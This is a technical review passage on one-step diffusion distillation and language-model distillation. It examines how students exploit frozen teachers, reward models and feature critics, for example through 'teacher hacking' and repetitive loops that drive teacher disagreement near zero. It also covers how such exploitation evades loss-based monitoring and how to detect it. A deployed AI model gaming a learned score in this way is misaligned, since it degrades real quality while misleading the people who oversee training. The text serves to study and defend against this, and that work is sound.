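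$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^\top (D_{\text{teacher}} - D_{\text{aux}})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^\top (D_{\text{teacher}} - x)\big].$$

The two sides have the same value, but their gradients differ once the auxiliary network's weights are held fixed. Subtracting the left side from the right gives a correction term, and SiD trains on a weighted combination:

$$L_{\text{correction}} = \frac{1}{t^4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^\top (D_{\text{aux}} - x)\big], \qquad L_{\text{SiD}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{explicit}} + L_{\text{correction}} .$$

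For a single noised image, the gradient of the correction term with respect to $x$ is, up to the factor $1/t^4$,

$$(J_{\text{teacher}} - J_{\text{aux}})^\top (D_{\text{aux}} - x) + (J_{\text{aux}} - I)^\top \Delta .$$

The teacher's input Jacobian is present even at $\alpha = 1$, where the explicit term vanishes. SiD differentiates through both networks, which makes each iteration about a third slower than in a comparable method without these gradients and raises memory use by roughly 50 to 70 per cent.

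### What happened when the weight changed

Zhou and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 students with seven values of $\alpha$ from $-0.25$ to $1.5$. They also tried the explicit term alone, which gave no meaningful results. At $\alpha = 0$, where the explicit term has full weight alongside the correction, the images were recognisable but too dark, and FID was poor. FID improved as $\alpha$ rose and was best at $1$, where the explicit term has zero weight, or $1.2$, where its weight is negative.

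This matters for the rule about frozen teachers because the explicit term resembles the other problematic losses. Gradient descent on it changes the image to bring the teacher's and auxiliary network's outputs closer together. At $\alpha = 1.2$, that term's contribution to the gradient through the teacher changes sign.

A Gaussian example shows why the explicit term fails on its own, even with perfect networks. Let the data be standard normal, and let the student multiply standard normal noise by $s$, so that $s = 1$ is correct. At $t = 1$, when the student is too narrow at $s = 0.5$, the gradient of the explicit term with respect to $s$ is $+0.09$, so descent makes the student narrower. The gradient of the correction is $-0.24$, so descent on it widens the student. If the auxiliary network stays accurate as the student changes, descent on the explicit term alone keeps narrowing the student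 until every noise pattern gives the same output.

In the same example, half of the explicit term plus the whole correction gives $-0.195$, the exact gradient of half the Fisher divergence. In general, $\alpha = 0.5$ follows the true gradient if the auxiliary network is exact. Zhou and colleagues got better FIDs with larger values of $\alpha$, which widen a narrow student faster and shrink a wide one more slowly. This may have helped because distilled generators tend to lose variety, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

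The loss value is of little use for monitoring a run. With an exact auxiliary network, the correction term averages to zero, so the total loss is $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{explicit}}$. At $\alpha = 1$ this is zero for any student, and at $\alpha = 1.2$ a worse student has a lower loss. A low loss with bad images is therefore not evidence of exploitation here, as it would be in other methods.

Some SiD runs were also unstable. On ImageNet, with batches of 1,024, FID fell quickly to about 2.6 and then suddenly diverged. Zhou and colleagues suspect that 16-bit arithmetic was the cause. Larger batches and a lower learning rate made training stable at $\alpha = 1$, but FID still spiked occasionally at $\alpha = 1.2$. In one such spike, it rose from 16.89 after five million training images to 78.92 after ten million, then fell to 7.45 after twenty million. The images at the spikes exaggerated uncommon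 features, such as nests with birds in them. This looks like the student briefly exploiting the networks until the auxiliary one adapted, but nobody checked whether that was the cause.

### Detaching the teacher can spoil the correction

The gradient formula suggests that SiD was right not to use a stop-gradient on the teacher. The first part of the formula contains $J_{\text{teacher}} - J_{\text{aux}}$. When the student is perfect, the ideal teacher and auxiliary networks are identical, so their Jacobians cancel. Detaching the teacher would leave only the auxiliary Jacobian, and the gradient would no longer be zero for a perfect student.

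Wu and colleagues tried this combination on their video model: half the explicit term plus the correction, with the teacher detached. The outputs were blurry. In the Gaussian example, the same loss is stationary at

$$s^2 = t\sqrt{1+t^2} - t^2 ,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.64$ at $t = 1$ and never more than about $0.71$ at any noise level. The student ends up too close to the average. For images that would mean blur, and for videos too little motion, which is also what Wu and colleagues measured. They blame an auxiliary network that lags behind the student. The example has no lag, so detaching the teacher could be a cause in its own right. This is an inference from one dimension, and one could test it by switching the teacher's gradient back on in the correction term alone.

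### Other distances and larger models

In 2024, Luo, Huang and colleagues, in *One-Step Diffusion Distillation through Score Implicit Matching*, generalised the correction. Let $y$ be the auxiliary score minus the teacher's score at $x_t$, and let $d$ be any differentiable distance function. They prove that one can obtain the gradient of the average $d(y)$, with the sampling distribution of $x_t$ held fixed, from the loss

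$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,d'(y)^\top\big(s_{\text{aux}}(x_t,t) + \epsilon/t\big)\Big].$$

With $d(y) = \|y\|^2$, this is SiD at $\alpha = 1$, up to a factor of two. In the algorithm as written, the gradient again passes through the inputs of both networks, because $x_t$ appears inside $y$.

Their preferred distance is the Pseudo-Huber distance, $\sqrt{\|y\|^2 + c^2} - c$. Its derivative, $d'(y) = y/\sqrt{\|y\|^2+c^2}$, has length at most 1, even on a batch where the two scores differ greatly. On CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, ten times the usual one, this version converged steadily, while SiD and Diff-Instruct were unstable from early on. Diff-Instruct is a KL method that sends no gradients through either score network, so the teacher's Jacobian can't be the only cause of the instability at that learning rate.

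Luo and colleagues also distilled PixArt-α, a text-to-image model with 0.6 billion parameters, into a one-step generator in two days on four GPUs. In a small user study with 17 prompts, people preferred the one-step images 45 per cent of the time and the teacher's 55 per cent. *Uni-Instruct* (2025) builds on the same theorem to cover a family of expanded $f$-divergences.

SiD-DiT extends SiD to transformer models. *FisherDistill* (Bhosale, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) evaluated SiD-DiT's one-step students of the text-to-image model SANA at two sizes. At 0.6 billion parameters, the student's FID was 28.94, compared with 26.38 for the 20-step teacher. At 1.6 billion, the student's was 28.86 and the teacher's 26.83. The approach therefore works well beyond CIFAR-10.

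### Why the video teacher may have behaved differently

By contrast, Wu and colleagues met extreme instability when they sent gradients through a 14-billion-parameter video teacher. Size is the obvious difference, but the loss may matter more. They describe the failed attempt as standard score matching with gradients passing through $x_t$, which appears to mean the explicit term alone. Zhou and colleagues saw the explicit term fail on CIFAR-10 with a far smaller teacher. The full-gradient run of Zhao and colleagues also left out the correction and produced poor images.

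The loss weighting may also explain why the run failed. The squared score difference in the loss carries a factor of $1/t^4$, which is 10,000 times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 1$. SiD cancels this factor and divides by the size of the teacher's own denoising error on the image, while Wu and colleagues' published algorithm keeps the factor. If the failed run also kept it, the gradient was dominated by the examples with the least noise, where the student's flaws are least obscured in the teacher's input and the teacher's Jacobian is least reliable.

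SiD's schedule runs from $t = 0.002$ to about 24, and half of its training examples have $t$ below about 0.97. It updates the auxiliary network once for each student update, which is not unusually often. Its success therefore doesn't come from avoiding low noise or from frequent auxiliary updates. Running the complete SiD loss on the video teacher, with SiD's weighting, would separate the remaining explanations from the effect of scale.

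### Perceptual losses

Many training losses pass gradients through a frozen network whose job is to extract features. The LPIPS distance in Physics Informed Distillation is one example. It compares two images $a$ and $b$ roughly as

$$d(a,b) = \sum_\ell \big\| w_\ell \odot \big(\phi_\ell(a) - \phi_\ell(b)\big)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\phi_\ell$ is the normalised output of layer $\ell$ of a pretrained classifier and $w_\ell$ is a set of weights fitted to human judgements of similarity.

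A student can in principle exploit the frozen network in LPIPS, because different images can have nearly the same features. Kettunen and colleagues showed in 2019 that a direct attack can make LPIPS rate visibly different images as similar. As a remedy, they averaged the distance over many random transformations of the two images, so that an attack has to work under all of them.

One likely reason LPIPS improved Physics Informed Distillation is that it compares each output with a particular target image. The distance is zero when the two match, and a way of exploiting the features for one target need not work for the next. A residual that lets gradients through the teacher has no fixed target. This explanation is an inference, and LPIPS can still cause problems. Song and Dhariwal replaced it with the Pseudo-Huber distance in consistency models in 2023 because LPIPS and FID both depend on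 networks trained on ImageNet, so training with LPIPS may make FID look better than it should.

### Critics built on frozen features

A discriminator can also use frozen features. In Adversarial Diffusion Distillation, a pretrained network extracts features from the student's images and from real ones, and small trainable heads on top learn to tell them apart. The student's gradient passes through the heads and then the frozen network. In the ablation by Sauer and colleagues, this adversarial loss did well alone. The distillation loss, which detaches its teacher's input, did very badly alone, so blocking a gradient path clearly did not decide the result.

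FisherDistill removes the trainable heads, which makes it easier to see what a critic contributes. It adds noise to an image at one fixed level, runs it through the frozen diffusion teacher, and pools the activations of a few layers into a feature vector $f$. Let $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ be the average features of real and generated images, and $\Sigma$ their shared covariance, slightly regularised. The critic is the direction from Fisher's linear discriminant analysis,

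$$u = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_r - \mu_g),$$

which separates the two groups best relative to the variation within them. The score of an image is $u^\top f$ minus the value halfway between the groups, and the student is trained to raise it. The averages and $u$ are constants in the backward pass. The gradient flows through $f$, and so through the frozen teacher, to the student.

Suppose a single feature has variance 1, with $\mu_r = 1$ and $\mu_g = 0$. If we computed $u$ once and kept it, the student would push its feature past 1, because a fixed critic always scores a larger value as more real. If we recompute $\mu_g$ as the student changes, $u$ shrinks as the gap closes, is zero when the means agree, and changes sign if the student overshoots. The student would likewise stop gaining from a direction that exploits the network as soon as that direction showed up in the student's average features.

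The pace of adaptation also matters. Bhosale and colleagues started from a SiD student on ImageNet with an FID of 1.52. When they updated the statistics 64 times per student update, FID worsened to 1.63 and the images covered less of the data's variety. Updating once per step, and scoring each batch with statistics from earlier batches only, gave 1.38. Keeping the critic off until the statistics settled gave 1.34.

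The choice of features also mattered. Using layers that barely separated real images from generated ones gave an FID of 1.69, about the same as using no critic. In a text-to-image test that started from an FID of 9.28, replacing $u$ with the plain difference of means worsened FID to 9.85, while the full direction improved it to 8.46. On the smaller SANA model, the method lowered SiD-DiT's FID from 28.94 to 25.24. These experiments don't completely isolate the effect of adaptation, because the paper's ablations include no run with the generated statistics frozen.

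### Drifting in a teacher's feature space

Deng and colleagues introduced the Drifting Model in February 2026. It trains a one-step generator with two forces: each generated image moves towards nearby real images and away from nearby generated ones. "Nearby" refers to distance in the feature space of a pretrained encoder. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Feature Drifting*, use the diffusion teacher's own hidden layers for this purpose. For features $\phi(x)$, the loss is

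$$\big\|\phi(x) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\phi(x) + V\big)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $V$ is the pull towards real features minus the pull towards generated ones. Both pulls are averages in which closer neighbours count for more.

This loss applies the stop-gradient only to the target, so the gradient $-2J_\phi^\top V$ still flows from the first $\phi(x)$ through the frozen teacher to the image. When the real and generated distributions match, the two pulls are equal and the gradient vanishes.

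Zhang and colleagues add noise to both real and generated images before extracting features. On ImageNet, a noise level of 0.1 gave the best FID, while clean images and levels of 0.02 and 0.5 did worse. They suggest that moderate noise smooths the feature space and suppresses high-frequency artefacts. FID alone can't confirm this because it doesn't measure which frequencies changed.

The suggestion makes sense when the flaw is a rapid ripple in the teacher's function. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies a ripple $\sin(kx)$ by $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the earlier function with the misleading slope, $x + 0.01\sin(x/0.0001)$, becomes practically a straight line. But averaging doesn't change a purely linear response to a faint pattern, which was the mechanism behind the adversarial arithmetic for CIFAR-10. Noise can help with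 that flaw only indirectly, by giving the teacher the kind of input on which it learned during training to ignore faint patterns.

The finished student reached an FID of 1.58 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, close to the 1.51 of DMD2, with no auxiliary score network. For SDXL, it scored 18.39 in one step, against 19.36 for the teacher. A known defect of the loss is that the generator, when trained on it alone, produced realistic but nearly identical images within a class. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for regions of real data that have too few generated neighbours. In their ablation, the penalty changed the best FID only from 1.688 to 1.669, so FID was not very sensitive to this defect, even though it is easy to see in the images.

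In *One-Step Distillation of Discrete Diffusion Image Generators via Fixed-Point Iteration*, Wang and Tong (2026) are also concerned with keeping a frozen network on familiar inputs. Their student outputs discrete tokens, each representing an entry in a codebook of image parts. The teacher re-predicts some of these tokens to make a target, and a drifting loss compares the student's image with the target image in the features of DINOv3, a frozen vision model. The gradient passes through DINOv3 and a frozen image decoder.

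A common way to differentiate through a choice among tokens is to feed the next network a weighted blend of codebook entries. Wang and Tong argue that such blends are unlike anything the frozen networks were trained on and that they bias the teacher's target. They therefore use only real tokens in the forward pass and the blend only in the backward pass. This makes the gradient approximate, but the student can no longer find a blend that corresponds to no image.

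### Reward models

Fine-tuning on a reward model has fewer safeguards than any of these losses. A reward model is a network trained to predict how people would rate an image. DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, and AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, both date from 2023. They freeze the reward model $R$ and change the generator to raise $R(x)$, with the gradient

$$\Big(\frac{dx}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_x R(x).$$

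The gradient goes through the reward model and back through the generator's sampling steps, and both methods can cut it off after a few of those steps to save memory. There is no target image. The reward model is a fixed critic, like the one in the single-feature example, so the plain objective does not change when the student finds a weakness in it.

Clark and colleagues found that generators trained for too long on an aesthetic reward lost variety. One of their remedies was to scale down the learned change in the weights, which gives a compromise between the original generator and the tuned one.

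Suppose a feature's mean $m$ starts at 0, the reward is $m$, and true quality changes by $m - 0.05m^2$ from its starting value. As $m$ increases, the reward keeps rising, but quality peaks at $m = 10$, returns to its starting value at $m = 20$, and is 15 points below it at $m = 30$. A penalty of $0.05m^2$ for moving away from the original generator would stop training at the peak, as would stopping early at $m = 10$. But the coefficient 0.05 can't be determined from the reward, so choosing the right penalty or stopping point requires some other measurement of quality.

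Learned scores can disagree with other measures even when no student is trained on them. In Bhosale and colleagues' comparison of one-step students of the larger SANA model, the student with the highest aesthetic score, 5.92, had the worst FID, 34.28. The teacher had an aesthetic score of 5.84 and an FID of 26.83. Training a student to raise the aesthetic score would reward increases in that score even if FID got worse.

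### What separates the successes

The table lists losses that send gradients through a frozen network to its input.

| Loss | Fresh noise on the input | What adapts to the student | Real images | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics Informed Distillation, no stop-gradient | No | Nothing | No | Distorted images |
| DreamFusion, full diffusion loss | Yes | Nothing | No | Unrealistic images |
| SiD, explicit term alone | Yes | Auxiliary network | No | No meaningful results |
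| SiD, $\alpha = 1.2$ | Yes | Auxiliary network | No | FID 1.92 on CIFAR-10 |
| Adversarial Diffusion Distillation, adversarial loss | No | Discriminator heads | Yes | FID 20.8 |
| FisherDistill on a SiD student | Yes | Feature statistics | Yes | FID from 1.54 to 1.34 on ImageNet |
| Teacher-Feature Drifting | Yes | Repulsion from current images | Yes | FID 1.58 on ImageNet |
| Reward fine-tuning | No | Nothing | No | Higher reward, less variety |

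No single column explains the outcomes. DreamFusion's full loss failed even with fresh noise, and SiD works without real images. In the methods that succeed, part of the loss changes with the student, so a trick stops lowering the loss once the student uses it widely. LPIPS succeeds without this, but it has a target for every image. Reward fine-tuning has neither, and it depends on early stopping or a penalty for moving away from the original generator.

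The two SiD rows show that adaptation isn't enough. They use the same teacher, noise and auxiliary network but differ in whether the gradient accounts for the student's changing distribution. So before blaming a frozen teacher's Jacobian for a failed run, one should check that the gradient would have been right with a perfect teacher. All of these conclusions are inferred from separate experiments that differ in many other ways. A controlled comparison would start from one working method, such as FisherDistill, and separately test freezing its statistics, removing its noise and replacing its real images, while recording the loss and the generated images.

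## What stop-gradient leaves open, and other defences

Stop-gradient prevents gradient descent from using the teacher's Jacobian to find outputs on which the teacher's answer happens to fit. But the student still trains to agree with a fixed, imperfect teacher, and it can reach such outputs in other ways. The best evidence for this comes from language models. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so no derivative passes through it from the teacher back to the student.

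### Teacher hacking with stored answers

*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as training in which the student keeps getting closer to the teacher but further from the true distribution, which the teacher only approximates. Normally we can't measure the student's distance from the true distribution of good answers, because nobody knows that distribution, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a third model, the oracle, to define it.

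The oracle had 3 billion parameters, the teacher 800 million and the student 250 million, and all three came from the T5 family of language models. In the main experiment, they summarised news articles. The oracle first wrote summaries of 25,000 articles, and both the teacher and the student trained on them. Training did not use the oracle again. The teacher then wrote one summary for each of 200,000 articles, and the student trained on this fixed set for 50 epochs, learning to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Tiapkin and colleagues measured the student's KL divergence from the teacher and from the oracle on articles kept out of training.

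Both distances fell at first, but later the distance to the oracle rose while the distance to the teacher kept falling. The labelled axis for the distance to the oracle runs only from 18.8 to 19.8, so the rise was at most about 5 per cent.

In classic distillation with stored targets, the student has no influence on the teacher's input, but it can still pick up the teacher's errors. Suppose the right answer is 1, the teacher's answer is 1.2, and the student starts at 0 and moves steadily towards the teacher's answer. Its distance to the teacher's answer keeps falling, but its distance to the right answer falls to zero and then rises to 0.2.

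Hacking differs from overfitting, because an overfitted student would stop improving on new articles even by the teacher's standard. But much the same remedies worked. Hacking did not appear when the teacher or the current student wrote new summaries for each batch, or when training lasted only one to three epochs. Writing two or three summaries per article also helped. In another test, Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of summaries fixed but used a half or a fifth as many articles. The student's distance to the teacher hardly changed but its distance to the oracle grew, so students that agree equally well with their teacher can differ in quality.

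Fresh data may only have postponed the problem. None of these students came close to matching the teacher exactly, and one that did would have all the teacher's errors, however varied its training data.

### Text that makes the teacher agree

When the student writes the training text itself, it also chooses what the teacher reads. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and a fixed teacher scores each token. Write $o_t$ for the token at position $t$, $s_t$ for the text before it, and $q$ and $p$ for the student's and teacher's probabilities. The descent gradient is

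$$g = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log q(o_t\mid s_t)\Big], \qquad a_t = \log\frac{p(o_t\mid s_t)}{q(o_t\mid s_t)} .$$

*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found what it calls student-induced teacher hacking even with the score behind a stop-gradient. On a fixed set of maths problems, the share of responses containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8 per cent before training to 48.4 per cent after. One response repeated the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" until the top predictions of the student and teacher always agreed and the median KL divergence between them was 0.0004.

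Yu and colleagues tested the teacher directly by taking loops that students had written and varying the number of repetitions. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence by a factor of 63. When the teacher continued such a text, it kept repeating the loop in 93 per cent of cases.

The formula shows why training doesn't correct this. The gradient at each position, averaged over the student's choice of token, is the gradient of the KL divergence between student and teacher given the preceding text. Inside a loop, the two models already assign nearly the same probabilities to the next token, so the gradient is almost zero.

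Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, saw the failure develop in three student–teacher pairs. Training went well at first. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all responses began to hit the length limit, and accuracy on separate test problems dropped sharply. They found that repetitive tokens received higher scores than other tokens throughout training, so their influence grew as they became more common.

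Part of the growth in length may have a simpler cause, a mismatch between the student's and teacher's stopping tokens. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, point out that a base model and a fine-tuned teacher often end their text with different special tokens. The teacher then gives the student's stopping token a low score, and the student learns not to stop. In their main experiment, which used one of the same students as Yu and colleagues, the probability of the student's stopping token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero. Treating the different stopping tokens as one action removed most of the growth in length.

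This explanation doesn't account for everything. A later burst of growth in another model family persisted despite the correction, and Luo and colleagues had seen the problem in models without the same declared mismatch. The controlled repetition test also doesn't depend on how the student stops. Repetition clearly raises teacher agreement, but it is less clear how much of the training damage comes from that.

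These results seem to contradict the finding that student-written data prevented hacking. Length may explain the difference, since a short news summary leaves little room for a loop, while the maths responses ran to thousands of tokens. The losses also differed, and nobody has separated the effects of the two factors.

### Teachers that favour wrong answers

A teacher can also mislead a student without any steering. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had students write 16 answers to each question and compared the distillation loss on right and wrong answers to the same question. They used two Gemma teachers and three Qwen teachers on five sets of maths and knowledge questions.

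The wrong answer had the lower loss for 21.7 to 65.6 per cent of questions. The share exceeded half in only four of the 25 combinations, all with Qwen models on difficult knowledge tests. Larger teachers were not reliably better. On the hardest of these tests, the share rose from 59.7 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to 65.6 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one.

Zhan and colleagues describe this as the teacher assigning higher likelihood to wrong answers, but their measure, which sums $\log(q/p)$ over the whole answer, also depends on the student. If the student assigns a correct answer a log-probability of $-80$ and the teacher assigns it $-100$, the loss is 20. If the student assigns a wrong answer $-95$ and the teacher assigns it $-110$, the loss is 15. The wrong answer has the lower loss even though the teacher assigns it a lower probability. The measure is still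 the relevant one for training, which minimizes this loss.

Much of the teacher's influence is on style rather than correctness. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) sorted the tokens of 8,192 maths responses into categories. On average, the teacher and student disagreed 3.5 times as much on style tokens, such as connecting words and formatting, as on mathematical tokens. The size of the disagreement sets the size of the update, so a student may spend much of its training learning to imitate its teacher's style.

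### Why score distillation still oversaturates

Score distillation shows a similar limit for images. It already omits the teacher's Jacobian, yet its images often have exaggerated colours and too little fine detail. *Rethinking Score Distillation as a Bridge Between Image Distributions* (McAllister, Ge and colleagues, 2024) explains these flaws by examining what the update compares.

In practice, score distillation uses classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a text prompt $y$. The teacher estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, written $\varnothing$, and the update follows

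$$\hat\epsilon(x_t;\varnothing) + s\,\big(\hat\epsilon(x_t;y) - \hat\epsilon(x_t;\varnothing)\big) - \epsilon .$$

The guidance strength $s$ is often about 100, so the difference in brackets dominates. McAllister and colleagues got very similar images when they left out the other terms. They interpret the difference as a direction from a source distribution to a target distribution of images that fit the prompt. The source should be the images that the student currently produces, but the formula uses images in general.

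A small example shows how this exaggerates colours. Let $x$ be the saturation of an image, and suppose that noised images in general have mean 0 and variance 1, while those that fit the prompt have mean 1 and variance 0.5. With Gaussian distributions, the average update moves $x$ in the direction $s(2-x) - x$ and stops at

$$x = \frac{2s}{s+1} .$$

With $s = 1$, the student stops at the correct saturation, 1. With $s = 100$ it stops at 1.98, almost twice the correct value, and with $s = 7.5$ it still stops at 1.76. If the source is instead the student's current images, with mean $c$ and variance 0.5, the difference between the two scores becomes $2(1-c)$. This is zero only when $c = 1$, so the student stops at the correct saturation for any guidance strength $s$.

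The example uses a perfect teacher, so the fault is in the comparison. Low guidance isn't a full solution, because the update then pulls the image towards an average and blurs it. McAllister and colleagues identify a second source of error, the use of one denoising step in place of the whole path from source to target.

*ProlificDreamer* addresses the first error most directly, because its auxiliary network learns the distribution of the current images. McAllister and colleagues report that this adds 200 to 300 per cent to the running time. Their faster alternative describes the current image's flaws in words and uses that description as the source prompt. They report that it produces more realistic images than standard score distillation does, with quality comparable to *ProlificDreamer*'s.

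### Frozen, refreshed and slowly updated teachers

If a fixed teacher is the problem, one could let the teacher change. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this idea for on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees extra information, such as the reference solution. No gradient flows into the teacher.

There is a case against both freezing the teacher and updating it to match the student at every step. A frozen copy of the student falls behind as the student improves, which limits what it can teach. A copy that follows the student at every step takes on the student's mistakes and no longer provides an outside reference. Options in between include a moving average, as in BYOL, and a teacher that stays frozen until the student's reward has improved. The case for waiting until the reward improves is that the teacher absorbs none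 of the student's drift between updates, whereas a moving average absorbs a little at every step.

There is little evidence for choosing between them. Robert and Qader found only one comparison that gave the teacher extra information. It was a limited test, and the teacher saw feedback on the student's attempt, such as error messages, instead of the reference solution. A more systematic comparison used past copies of the student as teachers and gave them no extra information.

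Giving the teacher the solution can also do harm. The teacher then has little need for words like "wait" and "maybe" that mark a change of approach, and the student learns to drop them. Robert and Qader cite measurements by Nicolicioiu and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter model. After self-distillation, the share of single attempts that were correct rose from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. The review calls this narrowing "collapse", though it is much milder than giving the same output for every input.

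### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it is meant to block | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh training text, or more varied prompts | Repeated fitting to the same teacher errors | Prevented hacking in summarisation (Tiapkin and colleagues), but loops still formed in student-written maths responses (Yu and colleagues) |
| Reference solutions in the loss | Drift towards text unlike any good answer | Accuracy rose from 29.7 to 35.7% when added to a drift penalty (Luo and colleagues) |
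| Penalty for drifting from the initial student | Sudden moves into unfamiliar text | Accuracy rose from 28.0 to 29.7% (Luo and colleagues) |
| Slowly updated teacher | An outdated target | No systematic comparison with informed teachers (Robert and Qader) |
| Teacher decides only the direction of updates | Large updates over style | Accuracy 7.8 to 10.4 points higher across five model pairs (Fang and colleagues) |
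| Several teachers | Errors specific to one teacher | Proposal |
| Teacher trained for robustness | Strong responses to tiny changes in the input | Proposal |

Reference data has the strongest support among the additions to the loss, but it also teaches the student something new. Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that the reference solutions alone don't explain the whole gain. With a different teacher, a student trained only on reference solutions reached 31.9 per cent, compared with 28.9 for ordinary on-policy distillation and 36.1 for their full method. They did not test reference data without the drift penalty.

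Several image methods described earlier also use real images, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of those images. One could test it by adding a loss on real images to Physics Informed Distillation while letting gradients flow through the teacher.

The drift penalty compares the student's token probabilities with those of its initial version. It discourages useful changes as much as harmful ones, which may be why it achieved little alone. Using fresh data takes more compute, because the teacher has to score new text throughout training. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes a method that reduces this compute by storing and reusing the teacher's scores, but any errors in the scores then persist. To compensate, the method gives more weight to responses that resemble what a student learns from problems the teacher solved,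 which improved accuracy by up to 2.7 points.

Yu and colleagues also limit the teacher's influence by capping the penalty for tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability. In addition, they train the student directly on tokens that the teacher rates as likely but the student does not. In their harder setting, these changes raised accuracy from 6.9 to 20.3 per cent and cut the average response from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. The teacher remained frozen, so changing the loss can repair much of the damage without improving the teacher.

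We can use the earlier example of an invisible pattern in a CIFAR-10 image to estimate how much using several teachers would help. A pattern aligned with one network's weights shifted that network's output by about 3.1. Suppose four networks have weights of the same size, 0.1, but with independent random signs. Many of the weights cancel when we average the networks, so the best pattern of the same strength shifts the average output by only about 1.2. Real networks trained on the same photographs would have more in common, so the benefit would be smaller.

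Neither several teachers nor a robust one would remove the double-exposure problem, because every ideal denoiser for the same data gives the same answer.

The experiment closest to robust training is the teacher calibration of Zhan and colleagues. They fine-tuned teachers to solve problems well while staying close to the student's way of writing, and report that students learned more from them. When they instead trained teachers to move away from the student's way of writing, the teachers still solved problems well, but students distilled from them collapsed. We therefore can't judge from a teacher's accuracy alone whether it is safe to train against.

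### Detecting exploitation

Agreement with the teacher is a poor sign of quality. *DiffGate* (2026) tested whether average disagreement between student and teacher could separate right from wrong answers. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, average disagreement scored 0.50 and 0.49 on two maths tests and 0.60 on a programming test.

*Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that 68 per cent of all tokens showed low disagreement with the teacher but came from responses with a wrong final answer. This partly reflects how often the student was wrong. The reported shares imply that about 92 per cent of tokens in wrong answers showed low disagreement, compared with 94 per cent in right ones. Monitoring only the loss would therefore barely distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

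The simplest test is therefore to plot the loss beside a measure of quality that doesn't come from the teacher, such as accuracy on separate maths problems. Luo and colleagues also recorded how many responses hit the length limit and how many ended in repetition. They counted a long response as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters compressed by more than a factor of ten. Both measures jumped at nearly the same step as accuracy fell. Another early warning is that the student becomes almost certain of every token. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) uses this sign to decide when to stop increasing the length of training responses.

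Without a quality measure, the shape of the loss curve may help detect hacking. In Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments, the distance to the teacher on new articles fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes when the data were fresh, but departed from that line when hacking occurred with stored data. This check requires no oracle, but a change in learning rate or a student too small to improve further could also bend the curve.

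One can also check a teacher before training. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures whether the teacher gives higher probability to the tokens in a student's correct answers than to those in its wrong answers. The paper uses this measure to try to explain why the most capable teacher it tested failed to produce a good student.

For image distillation, the second-teacher test described earlier is still only a proposal. The closest experiment so far is the oracle experiment, where comparison with an outside model revealed what agreement with the teacher had hidden. The second-teacher test also needs a baseline, because two good teachers differ slightly, so even a perfect copy of the first would have some residual under the second.

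Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the average squared residuals under the two teachers, $X_S$ the student's trajectories and $X_1$ the first teacher's own. The excess is

$$G = \big[R_2(X_S) - R_1(X_S)\big] - \big[R_2(X_1) - R_1(X_1)\big] .$$

If $R_1(X_S)$ is low and $G$ is well above zero, the student probably relies on errors particular to its own teacher. One would compute $G$ for students trained with and without stop-gradient, then repeat the training with the teachers' roles swapped. If each student did well only under its own teacher, a difference in teacher quality could not explain the result.

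A double exposure would still score well under both teachers, and a second language model would probably also continue a repetitive loop. Only a measure that doesn't rely on a similar model, such as checking the final answer or looking at the images, would catch these cases.
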